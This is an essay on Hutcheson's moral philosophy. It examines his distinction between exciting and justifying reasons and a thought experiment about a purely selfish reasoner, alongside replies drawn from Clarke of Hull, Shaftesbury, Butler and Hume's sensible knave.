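Rationalists said that virtue is conformity to reason. Hutcheson defines reason as the power of finding true propositions, so he takes this to mean conformity to truth, and he asks how an action can conform to truth.

Conformity to truth can't be what makes an action good if, in the simplest sense, it means that a true proposition describes the action, because true propositions describe bad actions just as well. It is true that respecting property tends to make society happy and encourages industry, and that God will reward it. It is also true that robbery disturbs society and discourages industry, and that God will punish it. Counting the truths doesn't help either, because whenever we can truly say something of a kind action, we can truly say the contrary of a cruel one.

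Probably no rationalist meant this, and Tilley remarks that the view is so clearly false that nobody needs to be told. A follower of Clarke would say that the truths about robbery are what is wrong with it. But then what is wrong with robbery is the harm those truths describe, and Hutcheson can ask why that harm should matter to someone who doesn't suffer it.

He also considers an interpretation that makes the claim true but useless, since it then amounts, he says, to "Virtue is Virtue; a wonderful Discovery!" On this interpretation, we should call an action virtuous only when we have some reason to think it is. That is good advice, but it applies equally to calling a taste bitter, and nobody concludes that bitterness is a kind of agreement with reason.

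Some writers had said that truth is naturally pleasant and that this pleasure would draw people to virtue. Hutcheson answers that we get the same intellectual pleasure from a proof that perjury and murder would make the public miserable as from a proof that honesty would make it happy. The selfish reasoner might greatly enjoy working out how the strangers' illness spreads and still have no wish to stop it.

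### Two kinds of reason

Hutcheson says that "the reason for an action" can mean two things. An exciting reason is a truth about the action that moves the agent to do it, and a justifying reason is a truth about it that wins our approval. He compares this with the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius's distinction between reasons for going to war.

A lover of luxury pursues wealth because wealth buys pleasures. That truth is his exciting reason, but it gives nobody grounds for admiring him. When a man risks his life in a just war, we approve because his action tends to protect our honest countrymen or because it shows public spirit. These are justifying reasons. Most everyday actions have only exciting reasons, and Hutcheson's examples include eating a bunch of grapes, drinking a glass of wine and sitting down when tired. He thinks we ought to let such conveniences influence our choices when they harm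 nobody, but few people would call these actions virtuous.

Tilley argues that an exciting reason is a truth that moves a person so far as she deliberates without faults such as ignoring what she knows or reasoning badly about it. A truth can therefore be an exciting reason for someone even if, because of such faults, it doesn't move her. Tilley rejects the reading, suggested by the word "exciting", that these reasons are merely whatever moves a person, however badly she deliberates. The selfish reasoner deliberates without such faults, so if it fully understands the strangers' illness and isn't moved at all, then on Tilley's interpretation it has no exciting reason to help them.

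### Where reasons for acting run out

Hutcheson imagines a conversation to show that exciting reasons presuppose affections. If we ask a being with self-love why it wants wealth, it will answer that wealth brings pleasure and ease. If we then ask why it wants pleasure, Hutcheson cannot imagine what proposition it could offer. It might truly say that it has an instinct to pursue its own happiness, but the instinct itself moves it, not the reflection that it has one. Similarly, rhubarb, which people then took as a medicine, strengthens the stomach, but the proposition "rhubarb strengthens the stomach" does not.

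The same thing happens with a benevolent being. It risks its life in a just war for the happiness of its country, and it serves its country because that country is a valuable part of mankind. If its affections really are disinterested, it has no further reason to give for caring about the happiness of mankind.

We can set out the argument as follows:

1. Anyone who acts calmly and rationally intends some end.
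2. Nobody intends an end without an affection, which must be self-love, hatred of oneself (if that is possible), benevolence or malice.
3. A truth excites us to pursue an end by showing that the end leads to something further that we desire.
4. So if we had an exciting reason for every end, we would desire each thing for the sake of another in an infinite series.
5. There is no such series, because we desire some things for themselves.
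6. So there are no exciting reasons for ultimate ends.
7. So every exciting reason depends on an affection that no exciting reason gave us.

Most rationalists could accept that we desire some things for themselves. The third premise is the one that they should resist, and Hutcheson asserts it more than he argues for it. His example is wealth, which people usually do want as a means, so naturally the reasons for wanting it are about what it leads to. A rationalist can say that a truth could also move us by showing that an end is good in itself, and that this wouldn't turn the end into a means to anything. (Philosophers still disagree about whether that is possible.)

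The second premise also gives Hutcheson too little support, because it doesn't show that the affection comes before the reason. A rationalist could agree that whoever helps the strangers desires their happiness, and add that the desire came from seeing that their happiness was worth pursuing. Hutcheson's list of four affections covers the kinds of desire there are, but not how we come to have them.

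Tilley raises a related objection, that Hutcheson writes as if his opponents had confused the roles of reason and desire. Hutcheson complains of "confused Harangues" in which people talk as if knowledge could move us when we had no end in view. Some of his opponents may have been confused, but others deliberately rejected the traditional division between the faculties of knowing and wanting, and repeating the division doesn't answer them.

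Tilley thinks that in these pages Hutcheson was mainly answering Burnet's argument that, because we judge our own affections and senses, we must have a standard that comes before them, and that this standard can only be reason. Burnet thought that by this standard reason could recommend an action to us, and lead us to do it, even if it satisfied no desire we already had. Though it is natural to read the pages as part of Hutcheson's case that moral ideas come from a sense, Tilley argues that they aren't, because a claim about what moves us wouldn't support that conclusion. A person might judge by pure reason that cruelty is wrong and still need some desire to make him act on that judgment.

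The dates support Tilley. Hutcheson first distinguished the two kinds of reason in a letter of 9 October 1725, replying to letters that Burnet had published on 31 July and 7 August. The letter of 31 July contains two versions of the argument. If Tilley is right, the argument about ultimate ends could succeed completely without settling whether the selfish reasoner would judge benevolence reasonable.

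Hutcheson's argument doesn't support egoism. He observes that nobody has ever offered an exciting reason for desiring one's own happiness. A selfish reasoner therefore can't claim that its own end is the rational one and that benevolent people pursue a second end without justification. Neither the selfish reasoner nor the benevolent person could give the kind of proof that Burnet asked for.

### A nature with only selfish affections

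Hutcheson describes the selfish reasoner almost exactly. He says the exciting reasons for "a Nature which had only selfish Affections" would be truths about which object or event would give it the most pleasure, and which means would get that object most surely or with the least pain and trouble. Whether an action helped or harmed the public would "neither excite nor dissuade" such a being, except so far as the state of the public affected the being itself.

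This answers the question about motive. The being knows that it could spare a thousand people a month of pain and that the dinner would be pleasant, but only the fact about the dinner moves it. If the strangers' illness might spread to its cook, that would move it too.

In one sense the being also makes no mistake. Hutcheson says that a man acts reasonably if he considers the actions in his power, forms true opinions about their consequences, and chooses the action that gets him the most of what his instincts incline him to and the least of what he is averse to. A selfish reasoner who takes the dinner meets this definition. Hutcheson also says that we call an end "most reasonable" when it contains more public good than any other in our power, but he is describing beings with public affections.

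The passage makes Hutcheson's view very clear, but it adds no further argument for it. He begins by asking us to suppose that a being already has certain affections, and then works out which truths would move it. Someone who rejected the argument about ultimate ends would have no reason to accept his description of the selfish nature. On his view, if we give the being public affections and change nothing else, the facts about the strangers, which it knew all along, begin to move it. If it has both selfish and public affections and they conflict, it follows the stronger.

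Scholars disagree about how large a role this leaves for reason. Darwall (2009), in *Hume*, places Hutcheson in a tradition with Hobbes, Richard Cumberland and John Locke that treats agency as "entirely instrumental", so that every motive is a desire for some naturally good effect of acting. That fits the *Illustrations* well. But Tilley reports that Darwall finds a larger role for reason in the *Essay*, published in the same volume, where reasoning sometimes gives rise to desires through conclusions that are not about means. Darwall doesn't claim that reason produces these desires by itself.

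Hutcheson makes a similar point in the *Illustrations*. He says that general ideas, such as the idea of the greatest possible sum of happiness, can suggest greater ends than we would have thought of without reflection. A man who is fond of his neighbours may start to think about his whole country, and come to want its happiness as well. He wants it because reasoning has given his kind affection a larger object, not because he has discovered that his country's happiness is a means to his neighbours'.

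Even on Darwall's interpretation, this wouldn't make the selfish reasoner benevolent. The same kind of reflection could lead it from wanting tonight's dinner to wanting all the pleasures of its life, and it might give up many dinners for its health, but it would only have a calmer and more far-sighted self-love. The man in the other example came to care about his country because he already had a kind affection that reflection could enlarge, and the selfish reasoner has none.

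### One happiness and a hundred

Some people argued that the happiness of a thousand people is a greater quantity than the happiness of one, so anyone who desires happiness must desire the happiness of the thousand more strongly.

Suppose we count one person's happiness as one unit. The selfish reasoner can keep one unit for itself, or give it up so that a hundred other people get one unit each. If it keeps the unit, the total is 1 and its own share is 1. If it gives the unit up, the total is 100 and its own share is 0. It can easily calculate all four numbers, and it agrees with us about them.

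The phrase "anyone who desires happiness" is ambiguous. Someone who desires happiness no matter who has it will compare the totals and give up the unit, while someone who desires only his own happiness will compare his own shares and keep it. The arithmetic doesn't determine which pair of numbers to act on. The selfish reasoner would give up the unit if it got two units in return, but it would do so just as readily if the hundred people got nothing.

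Hutcheson makes this point by asking for whom the happiness of a system (a whole community of beings) is a greater happiness. If it is greater for the individual who is choosing, the argument appeals to his self-love. If it is greater for the system, the argument can move only someone who already cares about the system. Knowing that a hundred happinesses are more than one will not lead a man without such affections to pursue them, he says, just as knowing that "an hundred Stones are greater than one" will not lead a man "who has no desire of Heaps" to pile up the stones.

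He treats the claim "It is best that all should be happy" the same way. "Best" means most good, and he asks for whom.

The example of the stones works well against anyone who thinks that the size of a sum is enough to make us want it. It works less well against a rationalist who thinks that each stranger's happiness is valuable to begin with. Such a person can reply that a hundred stones are no better than one because a single stone is worth nothing, whereas a hundred valuable things are better than one. Hutcheson would ask for whom the stranger's happiness is valuable, and the rationalist would have to say that it is simply valuable. The disagreement is then about whether one stranger's pain gives the selfish reasoner any reason to act, and the number of strangers no longer matters.

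### What makes us approve

All of this concerns what would move the being to act. A cautious rationalist could accept it and still say that the selfish reasoner would approve of helping the strangers, because it would see by reason that helping them is right. Hutcheson tries to rule this out by arguing that justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense.

Hutcheson first points out that we don't approve of an action just because it is an effective means to its end, since "the worst Actions may be conducive to their Ends". The justifying reason must therefore be about the end itself. He then asks what truth makes us all approve of pursuing the public good.

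One proposed reason for approving of the public good is that it is God's end. Hutcheson asks why we approve of going along with God's ends. If the answer is that God is our benefactor, he asks why we approve of going along with a benefactor, and he thinks we can only appeal to a sense. Another proposal is that the public good benefits the person who approves of it. He calls this intelligible but false, since a criminal may approve of a just sentence that will ruin him. A third proposal is that it is best for all to be happy. If "best" means morally best, the explanation is circular. If it means happiest for the whole system, Hutcheson asks why we approve of the happiness of a system. He doubts that we can find a reason for this, any more than for "our liking any pleasant Fruit".

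Hutcheson surveys candidate reasons, but this does not prove his conclusion. A rationalist could say that he stopped too soon, and that we approve of the public good because we see that it is right to pursue it, a truth that neither has nor needs a further reason.

Hutcheson's answer to this depends on a theory about where ideas come from. In the second section of the *Illustrations* he considers the claim that some ultimate ends are absolutely fit, not just fit for some purpose. If "fit" here means a simple idea, he says in a passage that Boeker quotes, "it must be the Perception of some Sense". A simple idea is one that we can't break down into others, like the idea of sweetness. Hutcheson followed Locke in thinking that the senses supply such ideas and that reason only compares and combines them. A rationalist who says that rightness is something we just see, and can't define, has therefore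 admitted a moral sense without meaning to. If the rationalist says he can define it, Hutcheson asks for the definition and looks for a sense or an affection hidden in it.

If the theory is true, this is a powerful argument. But Hutcheson relies on the theory here without defending it, and a rationalist can argue that reason does supply some simple ideas of its own, as Richard Price did thirty years later.

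Hutcheson handles the vocabulary of duty in the same spirit. Walschots (2022), in *Hutcheson’s Theory of Obligation*, notes that he calls "obligation" a confused word and "ought" an unlucky one. He finds only two clear things that people could mean when they say that someone is obliged to do something:

- He must do it to be happy or to avoid misery.
- Every spectator, or he himself on reflection, must approve of his doing it and disapprove of his leaving it undone, if they consider all the circumstances.

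We have stipulated that the selfish reasoner's happiness doesn't depend on helping the strangers, so it has no obligation in the first sense. It seems to have one in the second sense, because human spectators would disapprove if it chose the dinner. But this obligation is odd, because the selfish reasoner could learn of it only from people who have a moral sense, much as someone who can't see colours could learn from others that two colours clash. Learning of it would give the reasoner no exciting reason to act.

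### Why we call only virtue reasonable

If Hutcheson is right, people should find it natural to call a clever and successful villain reasonable. But they usually call only good conduct reasonable, which seems to support the rationalists. Hutcheson explains this usage as an understandable mistake.

We use reason to find the means to our ends, and we often fail without it, so we call actions reasonable when they achieve their ends. Most people who have thought about it also believe that actions that benefit the public benefit the agent too, in this life or the next. The moral sense also makes such actions pleasant to do and to watch. Since we assume that everybody has the same senses and affections as we do, we conclude that serving the public good is the only way for anyone to achieve all his ends. When somebody acts against the public good, we therefore presume that he is ignorant, mistaken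 or not paying attention, and we say that he has acted unreasonably.

These presumptions are fair about our neighbours, but they are all false of the selfish reasoner. It doesn't share our affections, it has no moral sense to make kindness pleasant, and in the dinner case kindness doesn't serve its interests. If we still want to call it unreasonable, Hutcheson would say we are using a habit of speech where the conditions that made it sensible don't hold.

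His distinction between calm affections and violent passions suggests another source for the habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to 17th and 18th Century Theories of Emotions*, Hutcheson thinks we call "rational" whatever we approve of on reflection, as opposed to what we want in the heat of passion, although the approval comes from affections. A man who thinks about mankind and wishes it well doesn't feel agitated, so he can easily suppose that he is using only his reason.

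These explanations take away one piece of evidence for rationalism, since people would call virtue reasonable even if Hutcheson's theory were true. But they don't show that the rationalists are wrong. Virtue might be reasonable in the rationalists' sense even if people call it reasonable out of habit.

### Opposite moral senses

Burnet points out that we judge our own affections and senses. Hutcheson replies that we judge affections with the moral sense. But he denies that we can call the moral sense itself morally good or evil, just as we don't call the sense of taste itself sweet or bitter.

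Reason can still correct the judgments of the moral sense. A compassionate person may think it cruel to punish a child, and then learn by reasoning that the punishment will do more good than harm. He may then approve of it, but he uses the same moral sense as before, because reasoning has only given him a more accurate view of the action.

Suppose, however, that one man's moral sense approves of kindness and another's approves of malice. Each would think at first that the other's sense was perverted. Hutcheson doesn't think the two senses are equally good, and he says any human observer would find the first more desirable. But he admits that this is because every human observer has a sense of the first kind.

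He therefore brings in an observer with no moral sense. By reasoning, this observer could see that the first man's sense tends to make him happy, because he enjoys being useful to others, and they love him and do him good in return. The second man enjoys doing harm. If other people have the ordinary moral sense, they will hate him, and even if they share his taste for malice, their self-love will lead them to seek his destruction. The second man could work this out and might decide, with some regret, to act against his own moral sense. The observer could thus discover that one sense is more advantageous than the other, as we call a taste healthy if it makes us like wholesome food, but not that one is morally better.

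This observer knows exactly what the selfish reasoner would know. If the selfish reasoner had to live near one of these two men, it would choose the kind one, who might help it and would be less likely to attack it. If it were never going to meet either man, it would have no preference, like the earlier observer without affections.

Hutcheson makes the comparison simpler than it is. The malicious man does badly because he lives among people who can resist him. A malicious tyrant with a strong army might do well for a long time, and an observer who counted only the tyrant's pleasures would then rank the two senses differently from Hutcheson. Hutcheson could plausibly answer that such tyrants are rare and rarely safe, but then the advantage of a kindly moral sense would depend on circumstances. This wouldn't affect his main point that someone who compares advantages is not perceiving moral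 goodness.

### The minds before mankind, and God

Some rationalists asked Hutcheson to imagine minds that existed before human beings and had no moral sense. They argued that such minds could have seen that it was more reasonable for God to give us a sense that approves of kindness than one that approves of malice.

Hutcheson grants that these minds could have foreseen that the moral sense we have would make mankind happy and be evidence that God is benevolent, and that the opposite sense would make us miserable and be evidence that he is malicious. They would have reasoned equally well about both arrangements and found truths about each. He thinks that if we call only the first arrangement reasonable, we are using "reasonable" to mean "approved by our moral sense". These minds had no such sense, so they wouldn't have approved of either.

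He then supposes that they could choose which sense mankind would have. Benevolent minds would have chosen the one we have, and malicious minds would have chosen its opposite. To the question of whether anything would be preferable before all affections, he replies "No certainly", unless there can be desire without affection. This reply depends on his definitions. If preferring is a kind of desiring, and desiring is an affection, then a being without affections prefers nothing. But the rationalists wanted to know whether one arrangement *deserved* to be preferred, and his definition of preference doesn't settle that.

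Balguy's charge that a moral sense makes virtue arbitrary is closely related. Hutcheson had already addressed a version of it, which held that if our moral ideas depend on our constitution, then all constitutions would have been "alike reasonable" to God. He distinguishes several meanings this could have and answers each.

The objection could mean that God would have had no exciting reason to choose our constitution over its opposite. Hutcheson agrees that if God had nothing in his nature like our kindest affections, we could hardly suppose that he had any reason for what he has done. But if God is benevolent, he had a good enough reason to choose our constitution, because it tends to make his creatures happy. Our moral sense and its opposite could each have given us the same immediate pleasure of self-approval. But the actions our present sense approves of also bring us the pleasures of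 all our other senses, while those the opposite sense would have approved of would have brought us torments.

The charge could also mean that God couldn't have *approved* of one constitution more than another. Hutcheson sees no reason to think so, because God may have something analogous to our moral sense, but of a higher kind. Or it could mean that we can't approve of God for making us as we are. Hutcheson answers that we can, because our constitution shows God's benevolence and our moral sense approves of benevolence.

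So Hutcheson has shown that a benevolent God would not have chosen our moral sense at random. He assumes God's benevolence here without proving it, which was fair in an argument with Clarke's followers, since Clarke believed in it too. But Balguy's worry still applies to the benevolence itself. If a malicious creator had made beings who approved of malice, they would presumably have approved of their creator, as we do of ours. Hutcheson can say that they would have been miserable, and that even a selfish reasoner could have seen this, but not that they would have been overlooking a truth about right and wrong.

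Boeker makes a similar point at the end of her paper. We can imagine a sense that approves of bad actions, or one that approves of whatever best promotes self-interest. So Hutcheson can't just say that an action is good if a moral sense approves of it. He also has to rely on an account of how human beings are made and why they are made that way.

### How far Hutcheson and Clarke agree

Clarke also thought that God made things to suit one another, and Sheridan argues that he and Hutcheson were closer than people usually suppose. She takes seriously Hutcheson's assurance that he wasn't trying to overturn the rationalists' theories. On her interpretation, both see the universe as an orderly system in which God has given each kind of creature a part to play. Hutcheson compares benevolence to gravity, which holds bodies together and is stronger when they are near one another. He thinks God gave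 us a moral sense so that we would enjoy doing our part. If Sheridan is right, the two disagree mainly about how we come to know what our part is.

Boeker replies that this picture was widely shared. Hutcheson could have found it in Marcus Aurelius, whose *Meditations* he helped to translate, and he more likely took it from Shaftesbury than from Clarke. She also thinks Hutcheson and Clarke disagree about something more basic than how we know right from wrong. Clarke based morality on eternal relations between things. Hutcheson says that relations are ideas we form when we compare things, not real qualities in the things themselves. If I look at two oranges, to use Boeker's example, I may form the idea that one is bigger, but the oranges have no extra quality that corresponds to "bigger".

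Hutcheson's other objection to Clarke is that things can be fit for bad purposes as well as good ones. This seems more damaging, because it would apply even if relations were perfectly real. Compassion is fit for making people happy, and violating their property is just as fit for making them miserable. Someone who knows how things affect people can use that knowledge to preserve mankind or to destroy it.

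Sheridan is right that Hutcheson kept much of Clarke's view of the universe and didn't consider moral approval a mere accident of taste. But what they share wouldn't help Clarke with the selfish reasoner. The reasoner could study human nature, conclude that God designed people to be kind, and agree that kindness suits them very well. It could then ask, as Hutcheson did, what reason would excite it to go along with God's designs.

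## Whether self-interest would lead the same being to benevolence

Hutcheson allowed that a purely selfish being would care about the state of the public so far as it affected him. This suggests a third answer, that perhaps other people's happiness always affects one's own, and anyone who reasoned well enough would notice this and be kind in order to be happy. The dinner case rules this out by stipulation. But few real choices are like the dinner case, and several writers of the period thought that kindness serves one's own interest in ordinary life, or at least over this life and the next together.

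### Shaftesbury on the pleasures of affection

Shaftesbury argued that self-interest leads to benevolence, mostly without appealing to rewards in heaven. In his *Inquiry Concerning Virtue*, revised for publication in 1711, he claimed that a person with strong affections for others has the main ingredient of happiness, and that a person with none is miserable.

He argues for this by comparing pleasures. The pleasures of the mind matter more than those of the body, because a cheerful man can put up with a good deal of hardship, but a man in despair gets no pleasure from a feast. And most pleasures of the mind, he thinks, either consist in kind affection or come from it. We enjoy loving people, we share their pleasures, and we like knowing that we deserve their love in return. Even a glutton wants company at dinner. Someone who sacrifices other people's interests to his own therefore gives up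 larger pleasures for smaller ones.

According to Garrett's introduction to Hutcheson, reproduced by the Online Library of Liberty, Shaftesbury saw virtue as a harmony with man's passionate nature, an idea he took from Cicero and Marcus Aurelius. The selfish reasoner doesn't have that nature. It loves nobody, so it gets no pleasure from loving, and we supposed it has no public sense, so it can't share anyone's joy. Most people enjoy being kind, but this gives it no more reason to be kind than other people's enjoyment of music gives a deaf man to buy concert tickets.

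A selfish being might still wish it were benevolent. In the conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a man with "full power of modelling his own disposition" who has to decide which desire to build his happiness on. Satisfying any strong desire is pleasant. But benevolence, Hume argues, is also pleasant to feel and to remember, and it earns people's goodwill, whereas avarice and ambition make them jealous. So the man would do well to choose benevolence.

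The selfish reasoner might make the same choice, though it would have to weigh the pain of pitying people it couldn't help. It would then have a selfish reason to stop being selfish, and afterwards it would want the strangers to be well for their own sake. This is the only way self-interest could lead it to benevolence in the strict sense. But it would have changed what it wants without discovering that the strangers' happiness was worth wanting. It would have given itself a passion for collecting coins instead if that had promised more pleasure.

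The selfish being can't make itself benevolent, even out of self-interest. Hutcheson insisted that we can't make ourselves feel an affection to gain a reward, even if we wish we felt it. Hume similarly observed that people who neglect their duty to society would like to be generous and humane, but fall short "because they do not feel themselves such." Someone with a little kindness could perhaps strengthen it by practice, but the selfish being has none to begin with.

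### John Clarke of Hull and the arguments against egoism

John Clarke of Hull thought that we are all selfish in this way, because everyone ultimately desires only his own pleasure, including freedom from pain. But he also thought that we naturally enjoy the happiness of our children and benefactors as directly as we enjoy the smell of a rose, and that we want them to be happy because we want that pleasure. It was "clear as Sun-shine" to him that the pleasure comes first and the desire follows. If he was right, kind parents are selfish in this sense and still treat their children well.

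Hutcheson thought he could refute psychological egoism, which is egoism about desires. *Francis Hutcheson and John Clarke on Desire and Self-Interest* (Tilley, 2019) reviews his exchange with Clarke and concludes that his arguments do not refute it.

In an early argument, Hutcheson said that if we loved generous people only because loving them benefits us, a third person could pay us to love the greatest villain, but money can buy only services, not love. Clarke of Hull replied that "love" is ambiguous. It can mean pleasure in someone's happiness, which nobody can buy, but egoism is a theory about desires. It can also mean the desire to help someone. The egoist claims that helping benefits us, not that having the desire does, since the desire itself is "an invisible Disposition of the Mind" and procures nothing. So we should ask whether we would have any desire, however weak, to do a villain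 an easy favour if we expected to gain a lot by it. Tilley thinks nearly everyone would.

Another of Hutcheson's arguments compares a friend with a garden. We stop caring about a garden when it no longer produces anything, but we don't stop caring about a friend who has ruined himself by helping us. Clarke of Hull answered that the friend still gives us something, such as the pleasure of gratitude, the hope of applause, or a reward from God. Hutcheson could repair the argument by supposing that we still want to help the friend when helping him brings us no benefit, not even pleasure. But an egoist denies that anyone would want to, so Hutcheson would be assuming what he has to prove.

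Hutcheson took these replies seriously and added new arguments in 1728 and 1729. In one of them, a gambler bets that a certain man will be happy, and the man is honest enough to settle the bet by saying truthfully whether he is. The gambler now wants the man to be happy, but nobody admires the gambler for wanting this. If all concern for others were self-interested, Hutcheson asks, how would the concern we do admire differ from the gambler's? Tilley suggests that it might be habitual and uncalculating. Society has good reason to encourage people who help others out of habit for the pleasure of seeing them happy, and it could train us to approve of them even if egoism is true.

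Tilley thinks Hutcheson's best argument may be about a friend in pain. God offers either to cure the friend or to erase all your memories of him. If you only wanted to stop feeling distressed, you wouldn't care which God did, but most people would choose the cure. An egoist can reply that deciding to abandon a friend is very painful, so the cure is also the more comfortable choice. We could add that God makes both decisions equally easy, but Tilley answers that this takes the case so far from human experience that people can't reliably predict what they would do.

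Tilley thinks the same reply works against Hutcheson's case of the dying man who decides his children's future. The reply explains why the man would choose their happiness, since he has nothing to gain by choosing their misery. But Hutcheson claimed that the man would care about the choice as much as he ever had, and the reply explains this less well unless the pain of that one decision is very great.

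Tilley's standard is demanding. He asks whether an argument could rationally force an egoist, or a neutral observer, to give up egoism, but an argument that falls short of that can still make egoism less likely. He is probably right, though, that looking into our own minds won't settle whether the pleasure or the desire comes first, because Clarke of Hull did so and found the opposite of what Hutcheson found. Tilley suggests turning to experiments. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson has argued from a long series of experiments that some of our desires are ultimately for other people's good. Tilley also mentions an experiment by Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) on whether people help only to escape painful thoughts about someone in need. He describes its support for Hutcheson's side as tentative, and notes that egoists have other explanations of helping.

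We can work out what the selfish reasoner would do without knowing whether human beings are egoists. On Clarke of Hull's theory, parents are kind to their children because their children's happiness pleases them. The strangers' recovery wouldn't please the selfish reasoner, so on this theory it would have no more motive to help them than on Hutcheson's, and would need some other kind of reward.

### Rewards from God

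Clarke of Hull thought that God gives a selfish being a reason to be benevolent. According to Garrett, he regarded divine reward and punishment as the basic support of morality. A selfish reasoner that expected to go to heaven if it spared the strangers, and to hell otherwise, would spare them.

Hutcheson asked why anyone who believed in universal selfishness should expect God to reward virtue. If every rational being acts only for its own advantage, so does God, and he has no reason to reward us because nothing we do can benefit or harm him. Tilley (2016), in *Hutcheson’s Theological Objection to Egoism*, sets out the argument in full. If God rewards the virtuous and gains nothing by it, he must want other beings to be happy for their own sake. And if God can want this, we have no good reason to think human beings can't.

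The argument depends on the assumption, which Tilley identifies, that if human beings desire only their own benefit, so does every other rational agent. An egoist could reject this and say that only human beings are selfish by nature. The selfish reasoner can reject it too, because it has no theory that everyone else is selfish. It could believe in a benevolent God just as it could believe that its neighbours are benevolent, and plan accordingly. It would find it a little awkward to admit that the wisest being of all cares about the strangers, but it could explain this by saying that God has different desires, much as Hutcheson would.

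Hutcheson did not object to people knowing that virtue is in their own interest. A being with both selfish and public affections may help others one day and neglect them the next. He says in the *Illustrations* that if it discovers that pursuing the public good is also the most likely way to make itself happy, it can satisfy both affections and will act more steadily. This is a sensible account of what sermons about heaven can do for ordinary people. The selfish reasoner, however, has no public affection to steady, so the same discovery would give it a new motive for kind actions, which would disappear if it stopped believing in the reward.

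### Butler

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman who had exchanged letters with Samuel Clarke as a student, published his sermons in 1726. He explained better than either Hutcheson or Clarke of Hull how self-love and benevolence fit together.

Butler thought that egoists misunderstood self-love. In the eleventh sermon, as Project Canterbury reproduces it, he separates the general principle of self-love from particular appetites and affections such as hunger, ambition, friendship and revenge. He says that desiring happiness is not the same as being happy, just as desiring riches is not the same as having them. In his view, happiness comes from getting the particular things we want, as when a hungry man enjoys his dinner because he wanted food. Benevolence is another such affection, and it conflicts with self-love no more than hunger does. Generosity can ruin a man, but so can drink or revenge,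 which people don't consider unselfish.

If Butler is right, a being that wanted only its own happiness would have nothing to be happy about, so we should also give the selfish reasoner hunger and other private appetites. Adding these doesn't bring it any closer to helping the strangers.

Butler also made fun of Hobbes, who defined pity as imagining a future calamity to ourselves when we see someone else's. Hobbes had gone on to explain why we pity our friends more than other people. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, Butler says that if we replace the word "pity" with this definition, Hobbes is explaining why we fear our friends. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it doesn't apply to Clarke of Hull, who could agree that pity is about the friend and add that we help him in order to relieve our own distress.

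Butler distinguished the two principles but thought they lead to the same conduct. In the first sermon, also from Project Canterbury, he writes that our greatest satisfactions depend on having "benevolence in a due degree". Near the end of the eleventh he goes further. He grants that virtue consists in pursuing what is right and good as such, but says that when we "sit down in a cool hour" we can't justify this or any other pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will be for our happiness, or at least not contrary to it.

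People have read this passage in very different ways. Butler seems to give self-love the final authority, which would be strange because he says elsewhere that conscience has authority over all our other principles. But "let it be allowed" may mean only that he is granting the point to an audience that cared a good deal about its own interest. Even read literally, the passage allows pursuits that leave our happiness unchanged as well as those that serve it. The selfish reasoner could therefore justify sparing the strangers if it lost nothing by doing so. But it would lose a dinner, so it couldn't justify sparing them by the standard of the cool hour.

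Butler says in the fifth sermon that reason alone is not "a sufficient motive of virtue in such a creature as man". He is answering somebody who thinks we should relieve distress out of reason and duty, and get rid of compassion as a weakness. Butler replies that we can't rely on reason alone even to keep ourselves alive. We know by reason that we need food and sleep, but we would neglect both if we didn't feel hungry and tired. So he thinks it is absurd to expect reason without compassion to make us look after other people.

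Butler is claiming here that reason is weak in human beings, which is different from Hutcheson's view that reasons presuppose affections. He says that God has no passions and that higher creatures may not need the help that our passions give us. So he leaves it possible that a being more rational than we are could see that it ought to help the strangers and do so without compassion.

Butler also thinks that compassion in other people restrains those who have none. A man with no sense of cruelty or injustice still has reason to fear the hatred of everyone who pities his victims, and he says this fear is often the chief restraint tyrants feel.

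Butler's argument that compassion is worth having is less useful here. He says compassion causes more delight than sorrow, but the first delight he counts is the sufferers' relief, which a selfish reasoner would leave out. Such a reasoner would count the calm satisfaction that Butler thinks usually accompanies compassion, and might also consider his warning that people who harden themselves against others lose their taste for all but the grossest pleasures.

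### The sensible knave

All these writers face the difficulty that a general connection between virtue and happiness can have exceptions. Hume thought that self-interest gives no excuse for preferring vice to virtue, "except, perhaps, in the case of justice", by which he meant mainly respect for property and promises. Society would collapse if nobody respected them, but it can survive a single theft. So Hume imagines a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is generally the best policy, follows it when people might notice a breach, and "takes advantage of all the exceptions."

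An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows when it would pay the knave to cheat. Suppose that cheating gains him 50 units of happiness whether or not anyone finds out. If someone does find out, he loses 200 through punishment, disgrace and the loss of future business. Let *p* be the chance that he is caught. Compared with staying honest, he can expect to gain

50 − 200*p*

by cheating. This is zero when *p* is one in four, so cheating pays whenever the chance of detection is lower than that. If the chance is one in ten, he can expect to gain 30, and if it is three in ten, he can expect to lose 10. The victim's loss doesn't come into it. Whether the victim loses 50 units or 50,000, the knave gets the same answer, unless a larger loss makes people look harder for the thief.

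Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. Because Hume thinks reason sets no ends, he doesn't accuse the knave of a mistake in logic. He says that honest people have too strong an antipathy to treachery for any profit to outweigh it, and that they value peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves. In his view, even a knave who is never caught has given up these things for "worthless toys and gewgaws." This may well be true of most people, but the selfish reasoner feels no antipathy to treachery, so it wouldn't give up any of these things by being treacherous.

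Hume has another reply that doesn't depend on the knave having a conscience. Knaves intend to cheat moderately and in secret, he argues, but then they give in to some great temptation and lose everyone's trust for good. This is a good warning for overconfident people. Someone who cheats ten times, with a one in ten chance of being caught each time, has about a 65 per cent chance of being caught at least once, and people often forget to work this out. The selfish reasoner wouldn't forget, and it could also allow for its own weakness when tempted, so it would cheat less often and more profitably than a stupid knave.

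### Creatures too weak to resist

The knave lives among people about as strong as he is. If they were much weaker, they could do less to him when they caught him. Suppose his loss from being caught fell from 200 to 40. Since he gains 50 by cheating, he would come out ahead even if they were certain to find out, and he would no longer have to keep it secret.

Hume considers the extreme case in *Of Justice*, an earlier section of the same *Enquiry*. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker than we are in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, strictly speaking. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

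A selfish reasoner in our place would not have even that restraint. The creatures' ability to reason would not help them. They could explain exactly how much they were suffering, and the reasoner would understand perfectly, but it would treat them well only so far as it had a use for them, as it has for its cook.

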